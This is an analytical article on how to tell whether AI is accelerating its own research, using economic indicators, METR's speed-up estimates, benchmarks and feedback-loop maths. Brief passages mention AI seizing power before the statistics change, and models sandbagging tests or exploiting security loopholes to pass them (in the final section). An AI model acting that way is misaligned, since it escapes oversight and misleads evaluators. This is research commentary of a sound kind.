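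The two strong results are weaker than they sound. For each indicator, the researchers simulated the values it might have had if its trend had stopped in 2010, and they call the evidence strong if the real value is in the top 5% of these. Capital's share of income has been rising for decades, so it passes the test by continuing to rise. The top 20% counts as at least mild evidence, so two or three of the 12 indicators would probably reach that level by chance.

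Nordhaus calculated that growth would pass 20% a year when capital received about 80% of all income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach that level around 2100. But a singularity is by definition an acceleration, so extending the earlier trend in a straight line can't show that one is coming. Commenters on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of his paper, also objected that the paper relies on a small amount of short-term data and a very particular model of technological change.

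The economists disagree about whether some indicators would rise or fall. Nordhaus expects capital to grow faster than output, while the Stanford team thinks each machine might produce so much that output grows faster. Nordhaus also expects real interest rates to drop towards zero as capital becomes abundant, but the Stanford team expects them to rise because people who foresee becoming much richer have less reason to save.

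All such figures lag behind events. The Stanford team averages each indicator over a year, so if a jump began three months ago, only a quarter of the latest value would reflect it. The figures also lag because businesses need time to reorganise their work around new machines. An AI able to seize power wouldn't have to raise national income first, so the most dangerous kind of singularity could be over before the statistics changed.

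### How much AI research does AI do?

Good's version should show up first inside the companies that build AI. The best-known measure of this is the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude "leads". Campbell (2026) reported in September that this share was 26%, up from below 1% in February, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" doesn't mean the model worked alone, and people still supervised it. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so an error in their judgement could affect the whole series.

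The share of research work an AI does doesn't measure how much it contributes to progress. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and nothing else had changed, the company would have finished its research only about 1.35 times as fast. The work Claude led might also have been the easier part. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, which would be much closer to what people want to know.

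The same caution applies to code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review had become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit its overall speed. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times faster, the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast overall. That overall speed could never double, however fast the coding became.

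OpenAI set a different milestone, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said that by its own measurements it had reached this milestone. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

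### Is progress getting faster?

Anthropic's yardstick is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In August 2026, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR's analysis came out on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR the benchmark scores of unreleased models and let it interview researchers. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's main result, that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

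The two figures have different baselines, so this doesn't show that Anthropic had almost reached its yardstick. METR compared the current pace with the past pace, while Anthropic's August statement compared it with the pace its researchers would have now without AI. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, the pace without AI would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level, and AI made it roughly 1.6 times faster again. The 1.6 figure would be higher if AI was already helping in the earlier period. METR called its 80% estimate highly uncertain, so nobody can say confidently whether the speedup from AI was above or below the yardstick of 2.

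In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated a far larger effect, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. They may have been right about particular tasks, but the company as a whole was nowhere near 12 times faster. Amdahl's law would predict this gap.

METR also explained how its estimate could be wrong. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on those than on others. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal. The estimate could also be too low for the coming months if AI takes over more kinds of research.

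Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and readers were told that they would have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster too. That concern is reasonable, but it means that companies have more reason to withhold evidence of an intelligence explosion when that evidence is stronger.

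Public measures show less acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace then stayed almost the same, with the best score rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

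The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the index tracks the best released model from any company, while METR followed one company and saw unreleased models. Different tasks may also explain the gap. If Anthropic's pace doubled after October 2025, its later releases should eventually pull the public index above its trend. If they don't, METR's estimate was probably too high.

Time horizons used to offer another check. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. An explosion should shorten the doubling time like this, but the shortening would have to continue, and later estimates of the doubling time were closer to four months.

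METR's tasks have since become too short to show how fast the horizon is growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, at the limit of what the tasks could measure. If the true figure was exactly 16 hours, it would reach 128 hours a year later if it doubled every four months, or 1,024 hours if it doubled every two. The same tasks would give "at least 16" in both cases.

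Tests with a maximum score can hide rapid progress. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. After that, scores hardly move even if AI is improving rapidly, so progress seems to stop just when it may be fastest.

### Could the loop sustain itself?

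A faster pace doesn't show that AI progress could keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (effect of AI on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The first measures how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, the second how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and the third how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. With invented values of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.6, so each round of improvement causes a smaller one and the acceleration can't continue without outside input.

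Researchers using the Epoch index to measure AI capability calculate that the feedback from AI into AI research would sustain itself if each extra point made that research 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

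Epoch's latest estimate of the trend is 14 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 9% per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after one year, while the threshold of 15% per point would require about a sevenfold increase. The 9% comes partly from engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which can be far too high, so the real loop may be weaker.

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. If its strength stayed at 0.6, algorithms would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.6)) as they would if their improvements didn't feed back into research. A strength of 0.5 is enough to double the pace, and at 0.9 the pace would be ten times higher. Progress would therefore pass Anthropic's yardstick well before the acceleration became self-sustaining, so passing it would be an early warning but wouldn't show that an explosion had begun.

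The loop can also weaken. Suppose training a model involves two steps that take 50 hours each, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, a 1.8-fold speedup. A further tenfold speedup of that step saves only another 4.5 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, and during the first improvement it would look just like the start of an explosion.

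Experiments may be another bottleneck. By one estimate, OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If good ideas are useless until they are tested on thousands of chips, an AI that has ten times as many ideas may not make progress ten times as fast.

They also distinguish the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that make AI useful elsewhere. AI might become superhuman at optimising code, where a computer can check every result, without improving nearly as much at medicine or management. An explosion in the narrow skills would then leave Stanford's economic indicators flat. The indicators could also rise without such an explosion, because rising revenue pays for more chips, and more chips produce better AI even if AI does none of the research.

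Exame reported in September 2026 that a paper by more than 20 researchers had used tentative extrapolations to suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such extrapolations assume that the trend continues, but the disagreement between Good and Cunningham and colleagues is about whether it will accelerate or level off.

### What outsiders might not see

The public sees each model only after its developer has finished testing it. In August 2026 OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington about Astra while its latest public model was GPT-5.6, so anyone who relied on public scores was a generation behind. This delay matters more as progress accelerates. If capability doubles every year, a model kept private for three months is about 1.2 times as capable as the public one. If capability doubles every month, it is eight times as capable. A company could also stop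 releasing its best models and use them only for research. Public scores would then level off even as the company's private models improved rapidly.

Test scores can also mislead evaluators. A model may score too low because it recognises the test and holds back, or too high because it finds a way round the task. The Sydney experts interpret the attack on Hugging Face as models exploiting security loopholes to solve the test they had been given. Evaluators can sometimes catch this by reading records of what the model did, but not from the score alone.

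The clearest evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration would come from a period when outside inputs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that the leading companies doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025. Growth this fast could speed up progress without any help from AI, so researchers have to estimate its contribution and subtract it. They lack a basic figure for that estimate, because no company publishes how much computing its AI systems use when they do research. If a shortage of electricity or money held chips and staff steady for a year, and capabilities still doubled faster each time, the result would be very hard to explain without Good's loop.
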